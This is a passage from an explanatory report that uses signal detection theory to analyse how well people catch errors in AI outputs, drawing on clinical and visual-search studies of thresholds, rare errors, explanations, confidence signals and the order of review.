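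Seven of the physicians had recently finished their residency, seven were senior doctors in other fields, and 14 were blood specialists at two levels of seniority. The suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of the first two groups but not those of the specialists, who started from a higher level and had less room to improve. After seeing the suggestions, the groups no longer differed significantly, but groups of seven are too small to show that they had become equally good. Reading the model's reasoning did not significantly improve the diagnoses further.

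This pattern is more credible than some other findings that weaker doctors gain most. Yu and colleagues grouped the physicians by job rather than by first score, so bad luck on the first answers could not put anyone in the weaker group. It also makes sense that a list helps people who know less about a field, even though at least nine of the ten suggestions must be wrong, because recognizing a rare disease when its name is next to the patient's symptoms is easier than thinking of it unprompted. However, every physician saw the list before giving a second answer, so part of the gain may have come from reconsidering the case.

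Yu and colleagues call a list "biased" if it omits the correct diagnosis. In an earlier test on 158 patients, a version of the same model left out the correct diagnosis about 30% of the time. With a biased list, the odds that a physician's second answer was no better than her first were 46 times as high as with other lists. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to almost 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

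The paper takes this as evidence that biased lists often mislead physicians, but much of the effect follows from the definitions. An answer counted as improved only if the physician reached the correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's output, and a list that omits that diagnosis is unlikely to help her reach it. A physician who ignored a useless list and kept her first answer would count towards the effect as much as one who was misled by it. Measuring harm would require counting the physicians who began with the right diagnosis and then gave it up.

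The cases may also explain part of the effect. In the earlier test, the models tended to do badly on the same patients that the admitting physicians had diagnosed poorly, with a correlation of about 0.6. A model's list is therefore most likely to omit the right diagnosis when the physician is least able to supply it. Reading the model's reasoning did not help in these cases.

Physicians rated the biased lists as much less useful, but they gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings can't show whether anyone had already noticed that it was missing. The researchers could have measured this with a small change to the experiment, by asking each physician how likely it was that the list included the correct diagnosis before revealing it. Comparing the answers for complete and biased lists would give an AUC for how well physicians detect that the correct diagnosis is missing.

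## Deciding how readily to reject

With a neutral threshold, the teachers who checked EduPanel's scores would have caught more of the planted errors but also rejected more of the correct scores. Signal detection theory has a formula for when that trade is worthwhile, based on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### The best threshold

Suppose a reviewer has read an output and has some evidence that it is wrong. Accepting it risks the cost of a missed error, and rejecting it risks the cost of a needless rejection, such as the time to redo correct work. On average, rejecting is cheaper when

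chance it is wrong × cost of a missed error > chance it is right × cost of a needless rejection

Before she reads the output, the odds that it is wrong are the share of wrong outputs divided by the share of right ones. Her evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which here compares wrong outputs with right ones. She should therefore reject when the likelihood ratio is greater than

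β* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

With two bell curves of equal spread, centered at 0 and d′, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at evidence x is d′ × (x − d′/2). At the threshold, x − d′/2 is c, so

c* = ln β* ÷ d′

The rule about β* holds whatever shape the curves have, but the formula for c* needs equal spreads.

A reviewer can also apply the rule without any logarithms. She should reject when she thinks the chance of an error is above

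cost of a needless rejection ÷ (cost of a needless rejection + cost of a missed error)

The threshold for rejecting an output is a 50% chance of error if wrongly rejecting a correct output is as bad as missing an error, and about 5% if missing an error is 20 times as bad. These thresholds only work if the reviewer's estimate of that chance already accounts for how rare errors are.

The harm attributed to a missed error should include only what a rejection would have prevented. If half of the wrong outputs she sends back return with the error still in them, rejecting a wrong output prevents half as much harm on average, and β* doubles.

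### A thousand outputs, fifty of them wrong

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong. The table shows what reviewers at each of three levels of discernment should do. One needless rejection counts as one unit of loss.

| | d′ | c* | Errors caught (of 50) | Right outputs rejected (of 950) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both mistakes cost the same** (β* = 19) | 1 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 49.9 |
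| | 2 | 1.5 | 16 | 6 | 40 |
| | 3 | 1.0 | 35 | 6 | 21 |
| **A missed error costs 20 times as much** (β* = 0.95) | 1 | −0.05 | 35 | 310 | 601 |
| | 2 | −0.03 | 42 | 157 | 309 |
| | 3 | −0.02 | 47 | 66 | 130 |

When a missed error and a needless rejection are equally bad, the reviewer with a d′ of 1 should accept practically everything. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, and her evidence is almost never strong enough to outweigh that. If she rejected more, the extra rejections would discard more good work than bad. She catches less than 1% of the errors, so an auditor who saw her log might mistake her policy for automation bias. Her colleague with a d′ of 3 can catch 70% of the errors with only six needless rejections.

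If missing an error is 20 times as bad as rejecting a right output, the weaker reviewer should reject about a third of the right outputs. Only one in ten of her rejections is then correct. A manager who judged her by that figure would probably tell her to reject less, which would increase the total harm. She would also score lower on Berger and colleagues' accuracy formulas, because they weight the two mistakes equally.

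Skepticism is still a poor substitute for discernment. The weakest reviewer would have to reject about 660 correct outputs instead of 66 to catch 47 errors, as the strongest reviewer does.

### When review adds nothing

A department can accept everything or reject everything without paying a reviewer. In the example, accepting everything leads to a loss of 50 if missing an error is as bad as rejecting correct output. If missing an error is 20 times as bad, accepting everything leads to a loss of 1,000 and rejecting everything to a loss of 950. Review is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss, compared with the better of these two options, by more than the reviewer's time costs.

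Suppose a needless rejection wastes 30 minutes. If a missed error also wastes 30 minutes, the reviewer with a d′ of 3 saves about 50 seconds per output, so her review is worthwhile only if she spends less time than that on each one. The reviewer with a d′ of 1 saves about a sixth of a second, so her review isn't worthwhile. If a missed error wastes 20 times as long, or 10 hours, the first reviewer saves about 25 minutes per output and the second about 10 minutes, and both reviews are probably worthwhile.

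A reviewer with a d′ of 0 never adds anything, because the best she can do is accept everything when β* is above 1 and reject everything when it is below 1. A department may still need somebody to check a sample of outputs, since otherwise it can't know how often the AI is wrong.

The calculation is simpler when a check always finds the error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that reviewed another AI's financial briefs and could look up each figure in the company's accounts. The instructions set the loss at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each error that escaped. By the paper's calculation, checking every line takes 27 minutes and is worthwhile when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The AI reviewer checked more when told errors were more common, though not in the way the paper's theory predicted.

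### What people do when errors are rare

The formula implies that a reviewer should accept more readily as errors become rarer. People tend to do this without being told, at least when they search images. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the 2005 experiment that made it famous, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search displays a little like baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

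Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that c changed with prevalence but d′ did not. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, c was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare than when about half the displays had one, and d′ did not change reliably. The true shift in c may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

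Professionals show the effect too. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professional searchers, and Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the effect among breast radiologists in a working clinic. They inserted 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep the cancer rate at about 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 in a laboratory session. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

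| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 70% | 88% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The radiologists needed stronger evidence of cancer in the clinic than in the laboratory. They may also have been slightly worse at recognizing it in the clinic, though the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

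Evans and colleagues suggest that this response to rarity, sensible in most of life, may serve screening badly. But a higher miss rate doesn't show that the clinic threshold was wrong. By the formula for c*, that threshold would be best if missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. The laboratory threshold would be best if it were 1.7 times as bad. If the radiologists had weighed the two errors the same way in both settings, then with a d′ of about 1.6, c should have risen by 2.9 from the laboratory to the clinic. It rose by less than 0.5. So they may have adjusted too little for rarity, or they may have cared less about misses in the laboratory, where no patient could be harmed.

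The effect also applies to each type of target separately. In the mobile game Airport Scanner, players searched luggage for 78 forbidden items. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognize. Still, a reviewer who often corrects an AI's dates could easily overlook the first drug allergy it invents.

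These experiments used images, so they are only a guide to how people review AI output. One likely difference is feedback, which reviewers of AI output often don't get. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. They also describe sorting experiments in which people who got no feedback did the opposite, counting more borderline items as targets as true ones became rare. As an AI system improves, some reviewers may likewise go on rejecting at the same rate by objecting to smaller and smaller faults.

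### A stricter threshold or a lapse of attention

When errors are rare, it is sensible for a reviewer to demand stronger evidence before rejecting an output, but not to stop reading. Both reviewers miss more errors, but the first does so in exchange for rejecting fewer correct outputs.

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold catches 84% of errors and needlessly rejects 16% of correct outputs. If she accepts 30% of the outputs without looking, she catches 59% of errors and needlessly rejects 11% of correct outputs. If she had raised her threshold for rejection instead, she could have reduced needless rejections to the same 11% and still caught 78% of errors. The lapses lower her measured d′ from 2.0 to 1.4 and raise her c from 0 to 0.5, so the tester might conclude that she had become both less able and more trusting.

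In an experiment by Fleck and Mitroff (2007), reported in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, d′ did not reveal why people missed rare targets. Participants looked for a tool among other objects. They missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% did, while false alarms fell from 0.7% to 0.06%. d′ was about 3.7 in both cases and c rose from 0.6 to 1.4, which looks like a pure shift of threshold. But a second group, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 27% of the rare tools before corrections and only 10% after. They had seen many of the tools but had answered "no" too fast to stop themselves.

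Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this explained misses in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray rather than under three. It seems more relevant to a reviewer who clicks "accept" on hundreds of short AI outputs an hour. Warnings may not help much, since the participants had been told that tools would be rare and to resist answering "no" automatically.

A reviewer may also stop searching too early. Wolfe and Van Wert argue that the rarity of targets changes two thresholds, one for deciding whether an item is a target and one for giving up the search. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. Giving up sooner can be sensible if time is short, but a reviewer who never reads the last paragraph can't catch an error in it, whatever her threshold for calling something an error.

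Boredom may matter even more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets and also raised more false alarms, so they were not simply more reluctant to report a target. In most of the analyses, the rarity of targets explained little once mind wandering was accounted for.

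Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect, because their statistical models were often close and two decades of research point to a shift in threshold as well. They also did not control when people's minds wandered, and some displays may have been both duller and harder than others.

A tester can look for lapses in attention by including a few glaring errors. A reviewer who sets a higher bar for rejecting will miss more of the borderline errors but still catch nearly all the glaring ones, whereas one who isn't reading will miss both. Accepting an output in less time than it takes to read is another sign of a lapse.

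### When the errors fall in one place

The formula assumes a reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong in the kind of case in front of her. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI's mistakes follow a pattern that its users don't know about. Their 46 participants, who were not medical experts, used symptoms to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They answered first alone and then with advice from one of two AI tools. One had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease, while the other had learned almost entirely from dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often.

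Each tool was wrong in half of the 60 cases shown, so the experiment varied which cases had errors, not how many. In the table, the catch rate is relative self-reliance, and the needless rejection rate is 100% minus relative AI reliance. Both rates therefore cover only cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed.

| | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (H) | 58% | 75% |
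| Needless rejection rate (F) | 45% | 88% |
| d′ | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| c | about 0 | −0.9 |

People using the dengue-heavy tool rejected most of its advice, and they rejected correct advice even more often than wrong advice. Von Felten and colleagues think some participants noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the tool altogether. If so, those participants showed blanket skepticism toward a tool that was no less accurate than the other one on the cases they saw.

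However, the participants had good reason to doubt a diagnosis of dengue. The instructions described it as very rare in Europe, with six locally acquired cases, but many patients in the dengue-heavy tool's cases had it. A participant who took the instructions seriously would repeatedly reject correct dengue advice. Part of the low score therefore reflects a threshold that is sensible for European patients, applied to a test in which dengue was much more common.

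The participants were not consistently skeptical either. Over the 60 cases with this tool, they diagnosed dengue more and more often, even before seeing its advice on each case. People can reject most of an AI's suggestions and still get an impression from them of what is common.

### Estimating the error rate

In a working department, reviewers aren't given an error rate such as 5%. The direct way to estimate it is to have experts thoroughly check a random sample of outputs against their sources. The sample has to include outputs that the reviewers accepted, since those contain the errors nobody has noticed.

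*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document because it is a particular piece of writing, not a sample from anything. That is a fair point about a single unusual legal brief, but a hospital that produces 1,000 discharge letters a month can sample them to learn how often such letters are wrong. The paper's other warning, that an auditor has to redo the work to find omissions, is harder to answer. An audit that skips this step will underestimate the error rate.

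Small audits estimate error rates imprecisely. If 5 of 100 sampled outputs are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If 20 of 400 are wrong, the interval narrows to between 3.3% and 7.6%. If an audit of 100 finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

A log of rejections looks like a cheaper source. If tests have established a reviewer's H and F, and she rejects a share R of her daily work, then

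share wrong = (R − F) ÷ (H − F)

If a reviewer rejects 70% of faulty outputs (H) and 10% of sound ones (F) in testing, and 13% of all outputs at work (R), then an estimated 5% of the outputs she reviews at work are faulty. But if her F at work is 8%, the estimate rises to 8%, and if it is 12%, the estimate falls below 2%. Few tests can measure F that precisely, so the log is better for noticing a sudden change than for setting a threshold.

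The next table shows how much a bad estimate of the error rate matters. It uses the same 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, and again treats a missed error as 20 times as bad as a needless rejection. Reviewers choose the threshold that would be best if the error rate were one-fifth or five times the true rate.

| Assumed error rate | d′ = 1: caught / needlessly rejected | Cost | d′ = 3: caught / needlessly rejected | Cost |
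|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 / 17 | 881 | 42 / 20 | 187 |
| 5% (correct) | 35 / 310 | 601 | 47 / 66 | 130 |
| 25% | 50 / 873 | 881 | 49 / 183 | 200 |

The weak reviewer goes from catching most errors to either catching almost none or rejecting nearly everything. In both cases she loses about four-fifths of the value her review added over rejecting everything, while the strong reviewer keeps more than 90% of hers. This follows from the formula for c*. A mistake in ln β* moves the threshold by that amount divided by d′, so the same mistake moves a weak reviewer's threshold further. The department therefore needs a good audit more when its reviewers are weak.

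Even a correct overall error rate can mislead when some kinds of output are wrong more often than others. Suppose that half the 1,000 outputs are routine, with 1% wrong, and the other half are complex, with 9% wrong. Using a separate threshold for each half lowers the total cost from 601 to about 460 for the reviewer with a d′ of 1, and from 130 to about 110 for the reviewer with a d′ of 3. Rates also differ by type of error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models, in which 1.47% contained invented material and 3.45% had omissions. With equal costs, β* would be about 67 for inventions and 28 for omissions.

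Overall accuracy also does not show how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The second system's errors may have been easier to predict, which would have let reviewers concentrate on the cases most likely to be wrong.

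All of these estimates go out of date when the AI changes. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, and the reviewer with a d′ of 1 keeps her old threshold. She used to reject about nine outputs needlessly for every error she caught, and now she needlessly rejects about 46. Among 1,000 outputs, her mistakes cost 382, while accepting everything would cost 200. The reviewer with a d′ of 3 would still be useful at her old threshold, with a cost of 81, provided the new model's errors are no harder to spot than the old ones. They may well be harder, so the department has to measure d′ again along with the error rate.

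## Changing the review process

A department that wants better reviews can warn its reviewers about the AI's mistakes, add explanations or confidence signals to the AI's output, or change when reviewers see that output. Any of these changes might improve discernment, or might only make reviewers more likely to accept or reject output in general. The same is true of changing who decides, such as by sending disputed cases to a second judge.

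### What a warning does to the two rates

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 outputs, 40 of them wrong. The table shows her results before any change and after four invented ones.

| | Errors caught (of 40) | Right outputs rejected (of 160) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 24 (60%) | 16 (10%) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After a warning that the AI makes mistakes | 32 (80%) | 39 (24%) | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| After reassurance that the AI is reliable | 16 (40%) | 6 (4%) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
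| With source documents beside each output | 30 (75%) | 8 (5%) | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| With source documents and the warning | 36 (90%) | 24 (15%) | 2.3 | −0.1 |

With the warning, she catches a third more errors, but she also rejects more than twice as many correct outputs. Her d′ hasn't changed, so she could have got the same result by deciding to be more suspicious. A manager who tracked only the catch rate would call the warning a success.

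If the catch rate rises and the needless rejection rate falls, discernment has improved. When both rates rise, as in the second and last rows, one has to calculate d′ to tell whether the reviewer has become better at spotting errors or only more willing to reject.

### Explanations under right and wrong advice

An explanation can raise discernment if wrong outputs tend to come with worse explanations than right ones, because the reviewer can then look for flaws in the explanation. If explanations sound equally good for right and wrong outputs, they can only raise or lower her overall trust in the AI.

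In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 short case descriptions with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each.

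The catch rates and needless rejection rates below are based on how often the radiologists' answers matched GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first diagnosis on its list. They are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues report separate figures for sound and faulty explanations.

| | Plain answer | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (first) diagnosis was right | 75% | 80% | 65% |
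| Catch rate (H) | 69–75% | 70% | 20–37% |
| Needless rejection rate (F) | 10–19% | 6–9% | 12–25% |
| d′ | 1.4 to 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.1 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| c | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI (points) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 2.5 |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. That is true compared with seeing the list, but not compared with seeing the plain answer. The reasoning and plain-answer groups both rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses, and the main difference was that the reasoning group rejected fewer correct ones.

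The radiologists don't seem to have relied much on checking the steps either. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was faulty, they accepted it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when both were right. They may have reached the diagnosis themselves and ignored the flaws in the argument, but in that case the argument didn't persuade them.

Some of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain answer, which could account for up to 5 of the 7 points between those two groups. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for the AI's correctness. But the format made no significant difference on the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong. The catch rate for step-by-step reasoning is also based on only four wrong diagnoses, and the three groups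 saw wrong diagnoses for partly different patients.

The list did worst at helping radiologists reject a wrong first diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so physicians stop considering anything else. But in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was lower on the same list. Their explanation wouldn't account for passing over it, so the order of the list may have mattered as much as its length.

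Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested visual explanations. They gave 222 radiologists and physicians in internal or emergency medicine chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, and some of the X-rays had an annotation showing where the suggested condition was visible. Annotations raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists. The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, but that gain could be due to chance. Because the two gains differ by about two points, the experiment is weak evidence that annotations help non-radiologists more.

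All the advice in this experiment was correct, so every wrong diagnosis departed from correct advice. The annotations lowered the needless rejection rate, but nobody knows how they affected the catch rate. If a physician with a d′ of 1 cuts her needless rejections from 20% to 14% just by trusting the AI more, her catch rate falls from 56% to 47%. If all the advice is correct, an experiment can measure only the drop in needless rejections. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* included wrong advice, and its participants overrode it no more often when they had explanations.

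Gaube and colleagues also varied whether they labeled the advice as coming from an AI or an experienced radiologist. When the advice was labeled as AI, the radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses on a seven-point scale, but not significantly more accurate.

### Confidence signals

Qazi and colleagues designed a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, to test whether confidence signals protect physicians from wrong advice. Its registry entry, written before enrollment began, describes a plan to enroll 50 physicians in Pakistan with at least ten hours of training in using language models. Each would diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and the recommendations for three of the cases would contain planted errors.

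Half the physicians see only the recommendations. The other half also see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a colour for each case. Three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour. It is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if the average is at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%.

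These two additions should have different effects. The accuracy figure is the same for all six cases, so it can't help physicians tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. It can only move their threshold for accepting recommendations, and a high figure may lower it, in a test where half the recommendations are wrong. The colour changes from case to case, so it can raise discernment if red appears more often on wrong recommendations. But the same physicians get both additions, and the main outcome is a score for diagnostic reasoning. If they score higher, it will be hard to tell which addition helped, or whether they became more discerning or only more suspicious.

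In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) model when an AI's confidence helps. They distinguish calibration from metacognitive sensitivity. An AI is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. It has high metacognitive sensitivity if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An AI that overstates its confidence by the same amount everywhere is badly calibrated, but its confidence may still separate right answers from wrong ones well. A user who takes its stated confidence at face value will accept too many of its answers. Developers can often correct calibration by rescaling the numbers, while improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model.

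Let p be a person's accuracy, q the AI's, and s the gap between the AI's average confidence on right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The person keeps her own answer when the AI's confidence is so low that she is likelier to be right than it is, and otherwise follows the AI. Her final accuracy is then

p × [qΦ(r) + (1 − q)Φ(r + s)] + q × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] ÷ s − s/2

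where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. The first part of the formula covers the cases where she keeps her own answer, and the second covers the right AI answers that she follows.

In expert review, Φ(r + s) is H, the share of wrong AI answers the reviewer sets aside, and Φ(r) is F, the share of right answers she sets aside. Since z(H) − z(F) = s, a reviewer with no other way of telling when the AI is wrong has a d′ of s, however accurate she is herself. Her own accuracy affects only where she should set the threshold.

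To test the model, Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and say which of four colours was the most common. Participants then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. They were right 55% of the time before they saw the AI's answer. The table compares their final accuracy with what the formula gives for a person who starts at 55%. The AUC is the chance that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

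| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | s | Final accuracy by the formula | Final accuracy observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 0 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 1.0 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 1.7 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 3.3 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 3.3 | 77% | 78% |

The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than did three of the AIs that were right 66% of the time, because people could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. A department that chose its software on accuracy alone would have picked a less helpful AI.

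In the model, displaying the AI's confidence can't improve the decisions of a reviewer who performs at chance, because she should follow the AI however confident it is. Nor can it help a reviewer who is more accurate than the AI even when the AI is most confident, because she should never follow it. The display is most useful when the AI is sometimes more reliable than the reviewer and sometimes less.

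The participants saw the right answer after each of their 100 trials, so unlike many reviewers they could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. They were also members of the public, and their task was judging dots. Few real systems are likely to predict their own errors with an AUC of 0.99.

### When the signal is wrong

A confidence signal has its own hits and false alarms. Suppose a system marks 70% of wrong outputs red, but also 20% of right ones. A reviewer who has a d′ of 1 without the signal combines the colour optimally with her own evidence. Half the outputs are wrong, and misses and false alarms are equally bad.

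| | No signal | With signal, all outputs | Where the signal is right | Where the signal is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (H) | 69% | 77% | 96% | 32% |
| Needless rejection rate (F) | 31% | 21% | 7% | 77% |

The signal raises her d′ from 1.0 to about 1.5. But when a wrong output isn't marked red, her chance of catching it falls by more than half, even though she is using the signal as she should. The example assumes her evidence is unrelated to the system's. In practice, an error that three language models miss may also be hard for a person to see, and the gain would then be smaller.

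Now suppose an update to the AI changes the kind of mistakes it makes, so that the system marks only 30% of them red. If she keeps trusting the colours as before, her overall catch rate drops to 51%, and she still rejects just as many right outputs. Her d′ falls to about 0.8, which is lower than with no signal. A department that shows reviewers a confidence signal therefore has to keep checking how often wrong outputs get a reassuring colour.

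The trial may make the colour ratings look more reliable than they would be in daily use, because the three models rate recommendations containing mistakes that researchers inserted. On a ward, they would have to catch ChatGPT's own mistakes, and one of the three, GPT-5.1, might fail to flag its own errors. The most useful result for a hospital would be how physicians handled flawed recommendations that were not marked red.

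Some proposals use confidence to decide whether reviewers see the AI's advice. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar suggests showing clinicians the advice only when they are unsure and letting the AI read the cases it is confident about.

### Layout and order

Colours and symbols can also influence reviewers beyond the information they carry. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI produced a confidence score for each finding, and a red triangle marked scores of 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, while the other eight had to record a provisional reading first.

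Radiologists who saw everything at once reported 20% of the findings with AI confidence of 55% to 59%, and 48% of those with 60% to 65%. Findings above the 60% line were probably a little easier to see, because the other group's reports also rose, from 25% to 40%, and its members rarely changed an answer after seeing the triangles. But the rise was about twice as large when the triangle was there from the start. The colours in Qazi and colleagues' trial could have a similar effect, because a tiny difference in average confidence can turn a case from orange to red.

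The experiment was designed mainly to test the order. The table uses the findings that radiologists were least likely to disagree on, because the answer key is most reliable for those. Each finding was either present or absent, so accuracy when the AI was wrong is again the catch rate.

| | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a provisional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (H) | 62% | 66% |
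| Needless rejection rate (F) | 4% | 6% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Radiologists who had to give a provisional reading first went against the AI slightly more often, whether it was right or wrong. This looks like a small shift in bias with no gain in discernment, though with so few participants even the shift is uncertain. Overall accuracy was similar, at 90% with a provisional reading and 91% without, compared with 94% for the AI alone.

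Radiologists seem to have kept to their provisional readings, revising only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. This fits research that Spitzer and colleagues cite, in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Showing the AI's advice late protects reviewers from some of its errors but also reduces how much it helps them.

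There are still reasons to ask for a provisional reading. It gives the department a running record of how well its reviewers read X-rays without AI, and it added no noticeable time in this experiment, where both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. It may also help beginners more. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, whereas some of the novices Jussupow and colleagues recorded never formed their own view once they had read the AI's.

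A full test of the order of review would give comparable reviewers the AI's input before, during or after their own judgment, and measure both rates in each case. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* compares two of these arrangements. Physicians think aloud while diagnosing patients and receive AI advice together with the clinical information, after an initial diagnosis, or not at all. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Project 3 Example* belongs to a series of experiments on how input from a simulated AI changes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram. In this experiment, the AI acts as a second reader, and the researchers vary how common the targets are. This is useful because the best order may depend on the error rate. A reviewer used to finding nothing may need the AI's input more after her own reading than before it.

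What reviewers read before they start can also matter. In *Humans supervising artificial intelligence*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2024) ran two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. The first varied what participants learned before the task, and the second varied how the information looked during it. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors, but a department that copies either design still has to check whether it changes d′ or only c.

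### Piloting a change

The department should first find out what is wrong, which it can do by testing its reviewers and comparing each person's c with c*, the best threshold for the department's error rate and costs. If c is far from c*, a warning or some reassurance may be all reviewers need. If c is about right and too many errors still get through, only a change that raises d′ will help.

Reviewers then take a second test under the new process, on cases that match the first set in difficulty, types of error and share of wrong outputs. As when testing a training course, half the reviewers take the sets in the opposite order, and a comparison group stays with the old process.

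A test of explanations or signals should include wrong outputs with convincing explanations or reassuring colours, and right outputs with poor explanations or warning colours, in the proportions the real system produces. If every wrong output in the test is marked red, reviewers can reject the errors by colour alone, and the test won't show whether they can catch errors that the signal misses.

Reviewers' opinions of a new process are a poor substitute for testing it. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study found the three formats about equally helpful, although one left them much worse at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Participants in Fogliato and colleagues' study found the AI more useful when they saw its output immediately, but they were hardly any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

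Pilots measure shifts in bias more precisely than shifts in discernment. The standard error of c is half that of d′, because c is half the sum of two z values and d′ is their difference. Suppose 16 reviewers each judge 20 wrong and 20 right outputs both before and after a change, with a catch rate of about 70% and a needless rejection rate of about 20%. The margin of error for the average change is then roughly 0.3 for d′ and 0.15 for c. Subtracting the change in a comparison group of the same size widens the margins to about 0.4 and 0.2. So a pilot can easily show a clear shift in c but a change in d′ too small to distinguish from zero. The department should then report the interval for d′ rather than claim that discernment stayed the same.

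If d′ has risen, the department should usually adopt the change, and if c has moved the wrong way, it can correct that by instructing reviewers. If d′ has fallen and the catch rate has risen, reviewers are rejecting more output but are worse at distinguishing correct output from incorrect output. The department could have caught as many errors, with fewer needless rejections, by keeping the old process and asking reviewers to be stricter.

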